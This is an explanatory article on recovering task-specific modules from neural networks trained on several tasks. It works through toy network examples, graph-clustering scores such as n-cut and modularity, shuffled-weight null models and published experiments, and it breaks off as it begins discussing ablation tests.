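# Testing for task-specific modules in neural networks trained on several tasks

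## What it means to recover task modules from a trained network

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function that consists of many small units, called neurons, and the connections between them. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one neuron influences the next. A neuron multiplies every number it receives by the weight on that connection, adds up the products together with a constant (its bias), and puts the total through a fixed function *f*. The result is the neuron's activation. For a neuron that receives the numbers $u_1, u_2, \dots$ it is

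$$a = f(w_1u_1 + w_2u_2 + \dots + b)$$

A common choice of *f* is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves positive totals unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. Another is tanh, an S-shaped curve that levels off at −1 and +1.

Neurons are arranged in layers. The input layer holds the data, the output layer holds the answer, and the hidden layers lie between them. In the multilayer perceptron, the simplest design, each neuron sends its output to every neuron in the next layer. In a recurrent network, the hidden neurons also send their outputs to one another from one time step to the next, so the network can retain information from earlier inputs.

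Training starts from random weights. Many thousands of times, an algorithm runs the network on examples, measures the error, and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce it. No programmer assigns functions to the neurons, so researchers have to examine the trained network to learn which neurons do what. They can examine the weights, which stay fixed once training ends, and the activations, which change with every input.

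### Training one network on several tasks

A multi-task network has weights trained on several tasks, either together or in turn. The tasks can share all their input and output neurons, or each task can have its own. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) tested both designs in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*. In the first, the network receives a pair of two-digit numbers and must either add or multiply them, keeping the last two digits of the result. Both operations use the same input and output neurons, so the numbers alone don't determine the right answer. Two more inputs therefore indicate the task: one is 1 and the other 0 for addition, and the reverse for multiplication. This is called a one-hot code because exactly one of the inputs is 1. In the second design, the network receives four numbers and must output *a* + *b* and *c* + *d*. Each sum has its own input and output neurons,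 so the network doesn't need a task code.

Other designs fall in between. *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks* (Shi, Ouyang and Qian, 2026) uses a network that must compute five results at once from a single pair of binary numbers (*a* + *b*, *ab*, *a*², *b*² and *a*(*a* + *b*)), each with its own block of output neurons. *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs* (Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo, 2024) uses one recurrent network for up to fifteen tasks, with a one-hot cue that stays on throughout each trial. In one task the network must respond, after a delay, in the direction of a stimulus. In another it must respond in the opposite direction, and only the cue distinguishes the two tasks.

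The layout of a network's inputs and outputs affects what finding a module shows about training. If task A has its own output neuron, the weights leading into that neuron can serve only task A, so finding them only shows how the network was designed. Separation deeper in the network, or between tasks that use the same inputs and outputs, has to come from training. Csordás and his co-authors chose their two set-ups with this in mind. Shared inputs and outputs push a network towards sharing weights, so they are the harder test of whether it will specialise. The harder test of whether it will reuse a computation it already has is to give each task separate inputs and outputs, which discourage sharing.

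### The recovery question

Suppose the tasks are separable, but an analyst who receives the trained network isn't told how they divide. Can the analyst find parts of the network that match the tasks? In *Neural Sculpting*, Patil, Michael and Dovrolis (2023) ask a closely related question: how can one uncover the simpler functions that make up a single complicated task once a deep network has learned it?

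The difficulty of recovering modules depends on what the analyst has besides the weights. With the weights alone, an analyst can look for groups of strongly connected neurons, but the weights don't show what each group is for. With examples of each task, the analyst can search directly for the weights that a task such as addition needs. This finds parts with known functions, but only the functions the analyst thought to look for. Csordás and colleagues object that modules found by clustering connections, or from activation statistics, may not correspond to any functional division. Patil and colleagues object that searching for known functions requires knowing the exact sub-functions beforehand (a sub-function is a computation that forms part of one or more tasks, such as holding a stimulus in memory). Neither objection is fatal, but methods that avoid one problem tend to face the other, and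 most remain at least partly open to one of them.

A very small network makes the rest easier to follow. It has six neurons: inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$, hidden neurons $h_1$ and $h_2$, and outputs $y_1$ and $y_2$. Task A is to deliver the value of $x_1$ at $y_1$, and it runs along the route $x_1$–$h_1$–$y_1$. Task B delivers $x_2$ at $y_2$ by way of $h_2$. The connections along these two routes have weight 1, and the four connections that cross from one route to the other have weight 0.1. To keep the arithmetic simple, let every neuron pass on its total unchanged, with no bias. Then

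$$h_1 = x_1 + 0.1x_2, \qquad h_2 = 0.1x_1 + x_2$$

$$y_1 = h_1 + 0.1h_2 = 1.01x_1 + 0.2x_2, \qquad y_2 = 0.1h_1 + h_2 = 0.2x_1 + 1.01x_2$$

Each output mostly follows its own input, with some leakage from the other. Anyone who saw the eight weights would sort the neurons into two groups of three without being told about the tasks. This is the easiest kind of recovery, and it works here because three different things are true: the task can be split into separate parts, the wiring is clustered, and the two groups do different work. None of these guarantees another, though it's easy to infer one from another.

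### Decomposable tasks, clustered wiring and separate functions

Whether a task can be split into sub-functions is a property of the task itself, independent of any network. Patil and colleagues define this precisely for Boolean functions, which turn one string of zeros and ones into another. They draw such a function as a graph whose nodes are inputs, outputs, and the gates between them. Each gate performs AND or OR or copies a value, with an optional negation on each connection. A sub-function is a set of nodes with strong connections among themselves and weak ones to the rest. Two sub-functions are *input separable* if they take their inputs from non-overlapping sets of nodes, and a sub-function is *reused* if it has two or more outgoing connections.

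A task may divide into modules in more than one correct way. In the experiments of Shi and colleagues, the composite rule *a*(*a* + *b*) is a sum followed by a multiplication, but it is also *a*² + *ab*, the sum of two of the other rules. A network could use either method, or neither. Failing to find the modules of one decomposition therefore does not show that the network has no modules.

A task can come apart completely and still leave no mark on the wiring. Take the two tasks of the six-neuron network and give it these weights instead:

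$$h_1 = x_1 + x_2, \qquad h_2 = x_1 - x_2$$

$$y_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}h_1 + \tfrac{1}{2}h_2 = x_1, \qquad y_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}h_1 - \tfrac{1}{2}h_2 = x_2$$

Both outputs are now exactly right, without the leakage of the original. But all four connections within each layer are equally strong, apart from sign, so any division of the neurons into a route for A and a route for B removes as much connection strength as it keeps. Training rewards correct outputs, and these weights produce them as well as any others do, so there is no general reason to expect training to produce separate routes.

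Structural modularity is the degree to which a network's connections are strong within groups of neurons and weak between them. Such a group is called a community when a clustering algorithm finds it, and a partition assigns every neuron to exactly one group. Graph theory provides scores for how good a partition is. In *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021) explicitly define their version of the property using only the learned weights, without reference to the data or the activations.

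That restriction makes the measure simple, but it also means that clustered wiring cannot establish that the clusters do different jobs. In the original six-neuron network, with its weights of 1 and 0.1, both outputs equal 1.21*s* if both inputs always carry the same number *s*. The two clusters then compute the same thing, although the wiring is as clustered as before. If $x_2$ is instead typically ten times as large as $x_1$, the leakage from $x_2$ contributes about twice as much to $y_1$ as $x_1$ does, through connections that any graph score would count as weak. How much passes along a connection depends on the activations as well as the weight.

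The clusters would also need functional modularity, the degree to which different parts of a network carry out different functions and can be disrupted separately. In *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization* (2021), Béna and Goodman point out that a modular network is commonly defined as one that breaks down into subnetworks able to operate independently. This definition conflates a structural property, the division of neurons into subnetworks, with a functional one, the ability of those subnetworks to operate independently. Their later paper, *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (2025), draws on the philosopher Jerry Fodor to list the properties a functional module should have. It should carry out a sub-function of something larger, respond only to certain types of input, have limited access to outside information, and leave other modules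 working if it is damaged.

These properties can occur separately, and they require different evidence. Recording activations can show that a group of neurons is active during addition but not during multiplication, but it can't show that addition depends on the group. To test that, the analyst has to intervene by silencing the group (called a lesion or ablation) and measuring which tasks the network then performs worse.

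Researchers disagree about how much a module's structure matters. *Clustering units in neural networks* (2022) argues for focusing on function, because clustered wiring is useful only insofar as it supports distinct functions, and distinct functions often have to exchange information anyway. Researchers also have to choose whether to define modules as groups of neurons or of weights. Csordás and colleagues prefer weights because two tasks can use the same neuron through different connections. In their view, a neuron can do little more than pass a signal along, while the weights on either side of it do the computation. A partition of neurons would then show heavy sharing between two tasks that have almost no weights in common.

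### Four possible findings

When an analyst goes looking for task modules, the search can turn out in roughly four ways.

The network may contain a separate part for each task. The original six-neuron network comes close, since most of what task A needs lies on one route and most of what task B needs lies on the other. People usually mean this when they ask whether a network is modular.

A network trained on several tasks may contain one part per sub-function rather than one per task, with several tasks using the same part. For example, the two delayed-response tasks of Driscoll and colleagues both require the network to remember a direction, but only one requires it to reverse that direction. A sensible arrangement would be a single memory for both tasks and a separate mechanism for the reversal. Such a network has real modules, but a partition by task would miss them because both tasks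 use the memory. Having one part per task is also not always better. Csordás and colleagues hold that a modular network should use different modules for very different functions and reuse the same module for identical functions. If their double-addition network had a separate adder for each pair of numbers, it would only appear to meet the first requirement, because both adders would have learned the same operation.

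Tasks may also be separable by directions but not by neurons, as in the rewired network above, where $h_1 = x_1 + x_2$ and $h_2 = x_1 - x_2$. If we plot its two hidden activations as a point on a plane, a change in $x_1$ moves the point along the diagonal (1, 1), and a change in $x_2$ moves it along the perpendicular diagonal (1, −1). Silencing the neuron $h_1$ spoils both tasks, since $y_1$ becomes ½($x_1$ − $x_2$) and $y_2$ becomes ½($x_2$ − $x_1$). Erasing the movement along (1, 1) sets $y_1$ to zero and leaves $y_2$ exactly right, so the tasks are fully separable along the diagonals. A set of such directions in the space of a layer's activations defines a subspace, which need not line up with single neurons. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, argue that researchers have often confused the claim that no neuron specialises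 with the claim that the computation has no modules. Only the first claim is true of the rewired network.

The remaining possibility is full sharing, where every task uses the same weights and directions. Suppose task A is to output the sum of the two inputs and task B is to output the negative of that sum. A network can compute the sum once, and its last layer can produce both outputs from it. Removing anything before the last layer that one task needs would then harm the other task too.

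Full sharing is hard to establish because the evidence for it is mostly failed attempts to find separate modules. If silencing each group of neurons in turn always damages both tasks, the network may be fully shared, or the tasks may separate along directions nobody tried. Large networks can also mix the four arrangements. Early layers might prepare the input in a way that every task uses while later layers split by task, so a single description of the whole network may be too coarse.

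### Why interpretability researchers want modules

Interpretability is the study of how a model's inner workings produce its behaviour. Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025), in *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, note that large models have too many neurons to explain one by one, and that a single neuron rarely has a clear meaning. They propose the functional module as a more workable unit. Filan and colleagues similarly argue that an engineer can inspect a modular system one module at a time and then combine the explanations.

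If a module does one job, an engineer could monitor it to see when the network uses that ability, or remove it to take the ability away. Soligo and colleagues mention auditing and direct intervention against undesirable behaviour among the possible uses. These uses require the module to be separate in function. If a group of neurons is separate only in its wiring, removing it may damage tasks the engineer meant to keep, or leave the unwanted ability in place elsewhere in the network.

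## Turning a network into a graph and finding its communities

A graph is a set of nodes joined by edges, and network scientists have many methods for finding communities in graphs. A trained neural network is easy to convert into a graph, so the same methods work on it.

### Nodes and edges

Filan and colleagues make every neuron a node, including the inputs and outputs. Two neurons in adjacent layers share an edge whose weight is the absolute value of the connection's weight, so −0.8 and 0.8 count the same. The edges have no direction, and the graph leaves out biases and neurons with no remaining connections.

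Convolutional networks, which process images, need a different kind of node. They slide small grids of weights, called filters, across the image, and each filter produces a channel, which is a map of where some pattern occurs. Because a filter uses the same weights at every position, Filan and colleagues treat the whole channel as one node. The strength of the edge between two channels is the sum of the absolute values of the weights connecting them, nine weights for a 3 × 3 filter. They leave out the input layer and the fully connected layers at the end.

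Edges can also come from activations. Soligo and colleagues run the network on many inputs and use the correlation between each pair of neurons' activations as the edge, which can link neurons in the same layer or in distant layers. *No Clustering, No Routing* (2025) does this for neurons in transformers, the networks behind current language models. It computes correlations over 1,000 contexts and drops every edge whose correlation is between −0.1 and 0.1.

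A correlation graph depends on the data as well as the network's weights. Take the six-neuron network with weights of 1 and 0.1, in which task A runs along $x_1$–$h_1$–$y_1$ and task B along $x_2$–$h_2$–$y_2$. If the two inputs vary independently and by the same amount, neurons on the same route correlate at 0.98 or more and neurons on different routes at 0.38 or less. If the two inputs are always equal, every correlation is 1 and the graph no longer distinguishes the two routes, even though the weights are the same.

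### Scoring a partition

Write $A_{ij}$ for the weight of the edge between neurons *i* and *j*, or zero if there is none. A neuron's degree $d_i$ is the total weight of its edges, and the volume of a group, vol(*X*), is the sum of its members' degrees. Let $W(X,\bar X)$ be the edge weight that runs between the group and the rest of the network. The normalised cut, or n-cut, of a partition into *k* groups is then

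$$\text{n-cut}(X_1,\dots,X_k)=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{W(X_i,\bar X_i)}{\mathrm{vol}(X_i)}$$

A low score means that little weight crosses between groups. Without the division by volume, the lowest-scoring cut would often separate a single weakly connected neuron from the rest. Filan and colleagues also interpret the score in terms of probability. If you pick a group at random, then pick one of the edges attached to its neurons with probability proportional to its weight, the n-cut divided by *k* is the probability that this edge leads out of the group.

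The modularity score *Q* compares the weight inside communities with what chance would put there:

$$Q=\frac{1}{2m}\sum_{i,j}\left(A_{ij}-\frac{d_i d_j}{2m}\right)\delta(c_i,c_j)$$

Here *m* is the total edge weight, and $\delta(c_i,c_j)$ is 1 when neurons *i* and *j* are in the same community and 0 otherwise. The term $d_id_j/2m$ is the expected weight between *i* and *j* if the edges were reconnected at random and every neuron kept its degree. A *Q* of 0 means the partition is no better than chance. *Reversing the Lens* (2025) repeats a rule of thumb that values between 0.3 and 0.7 indicate a strong partition.

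In the six-neuron network, the division by task puts four edges of weight 1 inside the groups and leaves four edges of weight 0.1 crossing between them. Each group has a volume of 4.4, so

$$\text{n-cut}=\frac{0.4}{4.4}+\frac{0.4}{4.4}\approx 0.18, \qquad Q=\frac{4}{4.4}-\left(\tfrac{1}{4}+\tfrac{1}{4}\right)\approx 0.41$$

If all eight weights are 0.55 instead, the total weight is the same, but the n-cut rises to 1.0 and *Q* falls to 0. No other division into two groups gives a lower n-cut or a higher *Q*.

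Rearranging the original weights within each layer can give $h_1$ both strong inputs and $h_2$ both strong outputs. The best partition of the rearranged network scores 0.18 and 0.41, the same as for the network that keeps the tasks apart. Its communities are {$x_1$, $x_2$, $h_1$} and {$h_2$, $y_1$, $y_2$}, roughly the front and the back of the network. But the rearranged network can't perform either task, because both outputs equal $0.2(x_1+x_2)$. An analyst therefore has to check which neurons are in each community as well as the score.

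### Searching for the best partition

Even a small network has too many partitions to check one by one, so the search relies on approximations. Filan and colleagues use normalised spectral clustering. They put the degrees on the diagonal of a matrix *D* and form the graph Laplacian, $L = D - A$, and its normalised version:

$$L_{\text{norm}}=D^{-1}L, \qquad (L_{\text{norm}}v)_i = v_i-\frac{1}{d_i}\sum_j A_{ij}v_j$$

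In the right-hand equation, *v* is a list with one number for each neuron, and the matrix subtracts from each number the weighted average of the neighbouring neurons' numbers. An eigenvector is a list that the matrix only multiplies by a constant, its eigenvalue. When the eigenvalue is small, strongly connected neurons have similar numbers. The algorithm takes the *k* eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues, which gives each neuron *k* coordinates. It then groups these points with k-means, which repeatedly assigns each point to the nearest of *k* centres and moves each centre to the average of its points.

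For the six-neuron network, the smallest eigenvalue is 0, and its eigenvector has the same value for every neuron. The next eigenvalue is 0.18, and its eigenvector is +1 for each neuron on route A and −1 for each neuron on route B, so k-means easily separates the two routes. *Spectral Methods in Complex Systems* (2025) explains that the smaller this second eigenvalue is, the more weakly the two halves of a graph are connected.

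Methods based on *Q* usually use the Louvain algorithm. Every node starts as its own community, and the algorithm moves nodes into neighbouring communities whenever that raises *Q*. It then treats each community as a single node and repeats the process until *Q* stops rising. Soligo and colleagues prefer Louvain partly because the analyst doesn't have to choose the number of communities beforehand, and partly because computing eigenvectors is impractical for large networks.

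### Trained networks against shuffled ones

An n-cut means little without a comparison, because any unevenness in the weights gives some partitions a lower n-cut than others. Filan and colleagues therefore compare each trained network with 50 copies whose weights they have randomly shuffled within each layer. This null model keeps the sizes of the weights and the number of zeros but destroys their arrangement. If the trained network has a lower n-cut than all 50 copies, they count it as more clusterable than expected from the sizes of its weights alone (p < 0.02).

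The six-neuron network would fail this test. There are 36 ways to place its strong and weak weights within the two layers. Six of them have the lowest n-cut, 0.18, so a shuffle matches the original's n-cut one time in six. Only two of those six perform the tasks. Shuffling can only detect an unusual arrangement in a network with enough weights to make arrangements with low n-cuts rare.

Their main experiments used multilayer perceptrons with four hidden layers of 256 neurons and *k* = 12. The networks learned to recognise handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) or items of clothing (Fashion-MNIST). A partition into twelve equal groups that ignored the weights would have an n-cut of about 11, and untrained networks had n-cuts between 10.2 and 10.4.

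After ordinary training on MNIST, the average n-cut was 10.02, against 10.17 for the shuffled copies. Filan and colleagues then pruned the networks while continuing to train them, gradually removing small weights until 90% were gone. The n-cut dropped to 8.88, but most of that drop came from having fewer connections, since the shuffled copies also fell, to 9.18. Dropout, which randomly turns off neurons during training, widened the gap between the networks and their shuffled copies more than pruning did. Networks trained with both dropout and pruning had an average n-cut of 8.35, against 9.25 for their shuffled copies. All five networks in each of these conditions had a lower n-cut than all 50 shuffled copies, and the Fashion-MNIST results were similar.

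Surprisingly, dropout tends to make networks more clusterable. *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), an earlier paper that this work superseded, points out that dropout might be expected to do the opposite, because it encourages neurons to use many inputs instead of relying on any one. That paper used *k* = 4 and 320 shuffles, and its results were less consistent on one dataset of small greyscale photographs (CIFAR-10). Of ten pruned networks trained on it without dropout, one was more clusterable than all its shuffles and five were less clusterable than all of theirs. With dropout, nine of ten were more clusterable than all their shuffles.

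These differences are statistically reliable but not large. An n-cut of 8.35 with twelve groups means that an edge chosen by the procedure above leaves its group 70% of the time, compared with 9% in the six-neuron network. The 2020 paper calls the trained networks "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense." In larger networks, the differences are also reliable but small. ResNet-50, a convolutional network trained on the ImageNet photographs, had an n-cut of 4.125 against an average of 4.185 for its shuffles, a difference of about 60 standard deviations but only 1.4%.

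Filan and colleagues also tested whether training alone produces the clustering. They trained networks on 60,000 images of random pixels with random labels. The networks failed to learn the labels, and none of the 20 had a lower n-cut than all its shuffles. When they cut the set to 3,000 images and trained without dropout, all ten networks memorised the labels and had lower n-cuts than their shuffles, averaging 8.75 against 9.15. So clustering appears when a network learns something. But random labels contain no sub-functions to separate, and the gap was at least as large as for digits without dropout. A lower n-cut than the shuffles is therefore weak evidence that a network has divided a task into its natural parts.

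### Do tasks with separate parts produce more clustering?

If clusters reflect separate computations, networks should cluster more when their task has parts that can run independently. Filan and colleagues built several datasets to test this.

In the "halves" datasets, each input is two images squeezed side by side into the space of one. In the *same* version, both images show the same class, and the network must identify that class. In the *different* version, the classes are random, and the network must add the two class numbers and give the last digit of the sum. This version should favor a network that processes each half separately and combines the results at the end.

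Convolutional networks tend to ignore where in an image a pattern occurs, so Filan and colleagues made "stack" datasets for them, with the two images in separate input channels. The network had three convolutional layers of 64 channels each. The table gives average n-cuts, with the average for shuffled copies in brackets, and the number of networks out of five that had a lower n-cut than all 50 copies.

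| Dataset | Pruned | Same: n-cut (shuffled) | Beat all | Different: n-cut (shuffled) | Beat all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST halves | no | 10.04 (10.10) | 2 | 9.87 (10.31) | 5 |
| MNIST halves | yes | 8.92 (9.04) | 3 | 8.46 (9.18) | 5 |
| Fashion halves | no | 9.78 (9.92) | 4 | 9.88 (10.25) | 5 |
| Fashion halves | yes | 8.45 (8.80) | 4 | 8.64 (9.05) | 5 |
| MNIST stack | no | 10.70 (10.68) | 0 | 10.55 (10.58) | 1 |
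| MNIST stack | yes | 10.35 (9.97) | 0 | 10.23 (10.02) | 0 |
| Fashion stack | no | 10.70 (10.70) | 0 | 10.52 (10.57) | 3 |
| Fashion stack | yes | 10.33 (10.11) | 0 | 9.95 (9.99) | 0 |

On the halves data, the gap between the networks and their shuffles was always larger in the different version. It grew from 0.11 to 0.72 for pruned MNIST networks, but only from 0.35 to 0.41 for pruned Fashion networks, whose n-cuts were slightly higher in the different version. The stack networks always had lower n-cuts in the different version, but only four of those 20 networks had a lower n-cut than all their shuffles, and all four were unpruned.

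The prediction therefore holds fairly well for multilayer perceptrons and only weakly for convolutional networks. The two versions of the task also differ in more than separability. Adding two classes is harder than naming one, and accuracy on Fashion halves was about 94% in the same version but 72% in the different one. A network in the same version can also solve the task using only one half of the input. A lower n-cut doesn't show that any cluster handles the left image or the right.

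Another experiment uses a network closer to a multi-task network in the usual sense. The network receives two random numbers, *x* and *y*, and has 512 outputs, each of which must equal a different polynomial. The polynomials are all possible sums of the nine terms $x^ay^b$, where *a* and *b* are 0, 1 or 2. Each of the eight terms other than the constant appears in 256 polynomials, so a network could compute every term once, more or less independently, and combine them at the end.

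The clustering here was much stronger. Without pruning, the n-cut was 9.81, compared with 10.19 for the shuffles. With pruning, it was 8.01, compared with 9.30, a gap more than four times as large as the one for MNIST without dropout. All ten of these networks had a lower n-cut than all their shuffles. If the clusters do match parts of the task, they should match terms that hundreds of outputs share rather than individual outputs. The n-cut can't show whether they match those terms either.

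Filan and colleagues also trained networks on two mixtures of MNIST and LINES, a dataset in which the network counts white vertical lines on a black background. In one mixture, both datasets supplied examples of all ten classes. In the other, LINES supplied classes 0 to 4 and MNIST supplied 5 to 9. If separate regions of a network handled the two kinds of image, the mixtures should have given lower n-cuts than either dataset alone.

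With or without dropout, networks trained on mixtures of MNIST and LINES had n-cuts between those of networks trained on either dataset alone. Without dropout, pruned networks scored 8.88 on MNIST, 7.36 on LINES, 7.96 on the overlapping mixture and 8.26 on the separate one. With dropout, the scores were 8.35, 6.85, 6.93 and 7.78. This might happen if the network simply averaged what the two datasets require. Filan and colleagues are cautious about the result because LINES is artificial and networks trained on it with dropout classified only 30% of new images correctly. They also gave no scores for shuffled copies, so these n-cuts reflect both the arrangement of the weights and their sizes. The result is ambiguous, but it doesn't support the idea that two kinds of input produce two communities.

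### Choosing the number and size of communities

Spectral clustering requires choosing the number of clusters, *k*, and a poor choice can hide the structure. Filan and colleagues repeated the experiments on pruned networks with other values of *k*. With 4, 7 or 10 clusters, at least seven of the ten networks in each condition were more clusterable than all 320 of their shuffled versions, but none were with two clusters.

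A likely explanation for the failure at *k* = 2 is that the way to halve a deep network with the lowest n-cut may be to divide it between two of its layers. In these networks, a division between the first and second hidden layers would have an n-cut of about 0.34 if weights were equally large on average in every layer. The measured scores were between 0.31 and 0.33 for both trained and shuffled networks. Shuffling within layers wouldn't change the n-cut of such a division, so the trained and shuffled networks would show no difference. Some of the clusters at larger *k* may also be pieces of layers, as in the rearranged six-neuron network.

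One way to choose *k*, the number of modules, is to use the eigenvalues. *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025) sorts them from smallest to largest and sets *k* to the number that come before the biggest jump. In the six-neuron network they are 0, 0.18, 1, 1, 1.82 and 2. Two come before the jump from 0.18 to 1, which correctly suggests two communities. The jump from 1 to 1.82 is equally large, but the eigenvalues are symmetric about 1 in any graph whose edges only join adjacent layers, so only the lower half is informative.

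Very uneven partitions can also have a low n-cut. Some networks that Filan and colleagues trained with an L2 penalty, which discourages large weights, had n-cuts close to zero because a few small groups of neurons had almost no connections to the rest. They retrained these networks until the n-cut was clearly above zero. This was understandable, since the near-zero values gave no information about the bulk of the network, but it meant they selected networks by the quantity they were measuring. Reporting the size of every cluster would have been safer.

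*Q* has a different problem with size, known as the resolution limit. Merging communities *a* and *b* raises *Q* whenever the weight between them exceeds $\mathrm{vol}(a)\,\mathrm{vol}(b)/2m$. This threshold shrinks as the total weight *m* grows, so in a large enough network even a weak link exceeds it. Suppose the network consists of several copies of the six-neuron network, with no connections between copies. With five copies, *Q* is higher when the two routes in each copy stay separate (0.81 against 0.80). With six copies, *Q* is higher when they merge (0.833 against 0.826), even though the routes themselves haven't changed.

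Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, avoid this with a score called the Constant Potts Model. It replaces the chance term in *Q* with a fixed number γ for each pair of nodes, so the size of the rest of the network no longer matters. Choosing γ replaces choosing *k*, and smaller values give larger communities. Shilov and colleagues found that no single value suited every mechanism, so they ran the search at six values, from 32 to 1,024, and pooled the communities. A neuron can belong to several of the pooled communities, so they do not form a partition. This may be an advantage for networks whose tasks share parts.

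### Many partitions with almost the same score

The choice of best partition can be nearly arbitrary. When every weight in the six-neuron network is 0.55, six different partitions have the same n-cut of 1.0, and only two of them follow a route from $x_1$ to $y_1$ and from $x_2$ to $y_2$. An algorithm would return one of the six without indicating that the others were just as good.

The usual precaution is to run the search several times from random starting points. Filan and colleagues found clustering less stable on ImageNet networks and raised the number of k-means starts from 10 to 100. *No Clustering, No Routing* runs Louvain 100 times and keeps the partition with the highest *Q*. Keeping only the best of many runs makes a poor result less likely, but it discards the most useful information, which is how much the good partitions differ.

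In *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities*, Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025) build a graph whose nodes are large components of Llama language models, linked when they matter for the same skills. They run Louvain at several resolutions and combine the results with a further round of clustering. When they cluster the skills in a similar graph, the communities do not match the categories psychologists use, such as memory and language, so even a stable partition may not be predictable from the names of the tasks.

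### The null model and the layers

In a multilayer perceptron, $x_1$ can never connect directly to $y_1$, but the chance term in *Q* is calculated as if any two nodes could be connected. In the six-neuron example, this gives an expected weight of 0.14 between them, and the missing connection lowers *Q* whenever a community contains both. Soligo and colleagues found that, as a result, Louvain tends to break modules into pieces that cover a single layer of weights. Input neurons make this worse because they often connect strongly to many parts of the network.

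To fix this, they first leave out the input neurons while Louvain runs, then assign each one to the community it connects to most strongly. Next, they merge neighbouring communities as long as this raises the sum of two scores. The first, isolation, is the average share of a community's edge weight that stays inside it. The second, the adjusted Rand index, measures how well the partition agrees with one made from activation correlations. It is 1 for identical partitions and about 0 for chance-level agreement.

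In small networks trained to form modules, merging raised isolation by 16.8% and agreement with the correlations by 33.7%. Leaving out the inputs raised isolation by 2.4% and lowered agreement by 1.6%. The gains from merging are less impressive than they look, because the merging step selects whatever raises those two scores. The diagrams are more persuasive because they show the repaired method finding communities that span several layers, which standard Louvain splits up.

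### Lost signs

Taking absolute values discards the difference between excitatory and inhibitory connections. In the rewired six-neuron network, where $h_1 = x_1 + x_2$ and $h_2 = x_1 - x_2$, no partition has a *Q* above 0 once the signs are removed.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Dale's Principle as an Inductive Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks*, keep both the signs and the directions. They split the weights into a positive and a negative part, score each part separately, and subtract the second score from the first:

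$$Q_{\text{signed}}=Q^{+}-Q^{-}, \qquad Q^{\pm}=\sum_{C}\left(\frac{S_C}{m}-\frac{O_C}{m}\cdot\frac{I_C}{m}\right)$$

For each sign, *m* is the total size of the weights and the sum runs over the communities *C*. $S_C$ is the weight inside a community, $O_C$ is the weight of all connections that start at its members, and $I_C$ is the weight of all connections that end at them. A community scores well if its members excite one another and inhibit outsiders. Wang and colleagues tried every number of clusters from 2 to 10, with five random starts each, and kept the partition with the highest score. They used this method to compare recurrent network designs trained on 20 cognitive tasks, and found the highest scores in their own design, where each neuron's outgoing weights all have the same sign.

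This recovers information, but it doesn't guarantee that the communities are meaningful. In the rewired network, the partition {$x_1$, $h_2$, $y_1$} and {$x_2$, $h_1$, $y_2$} has a signed score of 0.62. Both tasks need both hidden neurons, even though this partition appears to separate task A cleanly from task B.

### Rescaling the weights

The most serious weakness of weight-based graphs is that one function can correspond to very different graphs. Multiplying all the weights in a network by the same number is harmless. As *Scale invariance and statistical significance in complex weighted networks* (2025) shows, *Q* doesn't change, and neither does the n-cut. The trouble comes from rescaling individual neurons. In a ReLU network, as *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks* (2026) sets out, the following change to any hidden neuron leaves the network's output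 exactly the same for every positive α:

$$w_{\text{in}}\leftarrow\alpha\, w_{\text{in}}, \qquad b\leftarrow\alpha\, b, \qquad w_{\text{out}}\leftarrow\alpha^{-1}w_{\text{out}}$$

With α = 10 for $h_1$ and α = 0.1 for $h_2$, the strongest connections in the original six-neuron network become $x_1$–$h_1$ and $h_2$–$y_2$, with weight 10, followed by $x_2$–$h_1$ and $h_2$–$y_1$, with weight 1. The division by task still has an n-cut of 0.18, but the n-cut of the division into front and back, {$x_1$, $x_2$, $h_1$} and {$h_2$, $y_1$, $y_2$}, falls from 1.0 to 0.02, making it the best partition by far. The algorithm now divides the network by layer instead of by task, even though the network computes exactly what it did before.

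Filan and colleagues noticed this problem when they trained networks to have low n-cuts, because a network could lower its n-cut by rescaling alone. They therefore rescaled every hidden neuron after each training step so that the vector of its incoming weights and bias had length √2. The same correction restores the division by task in the example. However, they describe it only for that kind of training, and they measured their other multilayer perceptrons without rescaling the trained weights. Real training probably doesn't produce rescalings as extreme as the one above, but the n-cut alone doesn't show how much of its value is due to rescaling.

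Graphs built from activations mostly escape the problem. Rescaling a neuron multiplies its activation by α on every input, and that leaves its correlations with other neurons unchanged. The graph that Shilov and colleagues built has a similar advantage. They worked with Llama-3.1-8B, a language model, and scored each neuron's influence on the predicted next word (strictly a token, which may be part of a word) as

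$$a=\left|h\,\frac{\partial \log p(\hat y)}{\partial h}\right|$$

where *h* is the neuron's activation and $p(\hat y)$ is the probability of the model's top prediction. If *h* becomes ten times larger and its outgoing weights ten times smaller, the derivative shrinks by the same factor and *a* stays the same.

For each of ten million pieces of text, Shilov and colleagues listed the five most influential neurons in every layer. Two neurons share an edge if they appear together in these lists at least eight standard deviations more often than their individual frequencies predict. Without this correction, which serves as the null model, a few neurons that influence almost everything would link to all the others. They found thousands of communities, most of them small. One has six neurons spread over six layers and makes words that begin with a vowel more likely after "an". When they checked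 the communities by removing neurons on new text, the communities could account for at least one layer's contribution to the prediction in 10.3% of cases.

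## Testing whether a community does a task's work

Connecting a group of neurons to a task takes more evidence than clustering provides, and some kinds of evidence are much stronger than others. From weakest to strongest, an analyst can show:

- that the group's activity changes with the task
- that the partition agrees with task labels the algorithm never used
- that the network fails at the task without the group (necessity)
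- that the group can do the task without the rest of the network (sufficiency)
- that silencing two groups harms two tasks in opposite ways, on data that played no part in finding the groups (double dissociation)

### Activity that varies with the task

In *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) reused the MNIST halves images, which show two digits side by side for the network to add. They clustered the neurons of multilayer perceptrons and made a picture of each first-layer cluster from the correlations between its neurons' activations and the pixels. Almost every picture was concentrated in the left or right half of the image. Pictures of random groups of neurons were less one-sided.

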